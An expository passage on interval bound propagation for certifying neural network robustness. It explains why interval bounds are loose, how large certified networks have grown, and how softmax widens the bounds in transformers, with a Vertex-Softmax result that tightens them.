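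Interval certificates give users little information about the robustness of ordinary deep networks. If a network's tightness is 0.001, as Mao and colleagues measured for a PGD-trained network, IBP can certify only about a thousandth of the radius that exact output ranges would allow. If exact ranges could prove robustness at 2/255, for example, IBP could prove it only up to about 0.002/255. A certificate at that radius rules out no attacks by someone who has to submit an 8-bit image, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255 and the certified box therefore contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

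For a given network, a smaller ε always tightens the interval bounds. But IBP alone doesn't work best on benchmarks with a small ε, because the networks trained for them usually have looser intervals. At 8/255, the range for the true error is narrow, but most images aren't certified because the networks either mislabel them or can be fooled by an attack on them.

### How large the certified networks are

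Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet network, with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden neurons, was the largest network with nontrivial verified bounds in 2018. Certified image classifiers have not grown much since. Kaulen and colleagues call a seven-layer convolutional network the de facto standard for evaluating certified training, and De Palma uses almost the same network for ImageNet. Some of his certificates come from branch and bound with tighter bounds, rather than from interval bounds alone.

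Cullen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scaling to time and memory. Both do limit tighter methods, but IBP needs little of either. You could run it on a much larger network, but its intervals would probably be too wide to prove anything.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add another source of excess width. Their attention layers compute a score for each token, use a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and use these weights to average information from the tokens. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

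If two tokens have scores in [−1, 1], each exponential is between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum is between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1. If the scores vary independently, the exact range is 0.12 to 0.88. A token's weight is highest when its own score is 1 and the other score is −1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that a softmax-weighted average reaches its extreme values when every score is at one end of its interval. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ such combinations, but after sorting the tokens by the values being averaged, a verifier needs to check only a number proportional to n. In a CROWN-style verifier, the resulting bound substantially increased the share of images certified for attention models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

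They also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. If the two scores in the example always rise and fall together, both weights stay at 0.5, but the tightest bound from their intervals is still 0.12 to 0.88.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as at a very early stage. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have only two or three layers. One was trained partly with IBP bounds, for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. For language models, Xie and Alanwar obtained interval certificates for Mamba and related models with two layers and a width of 64. Informative interval certificates for transformers seem to stop at about this size, and the language models people use are far larger.
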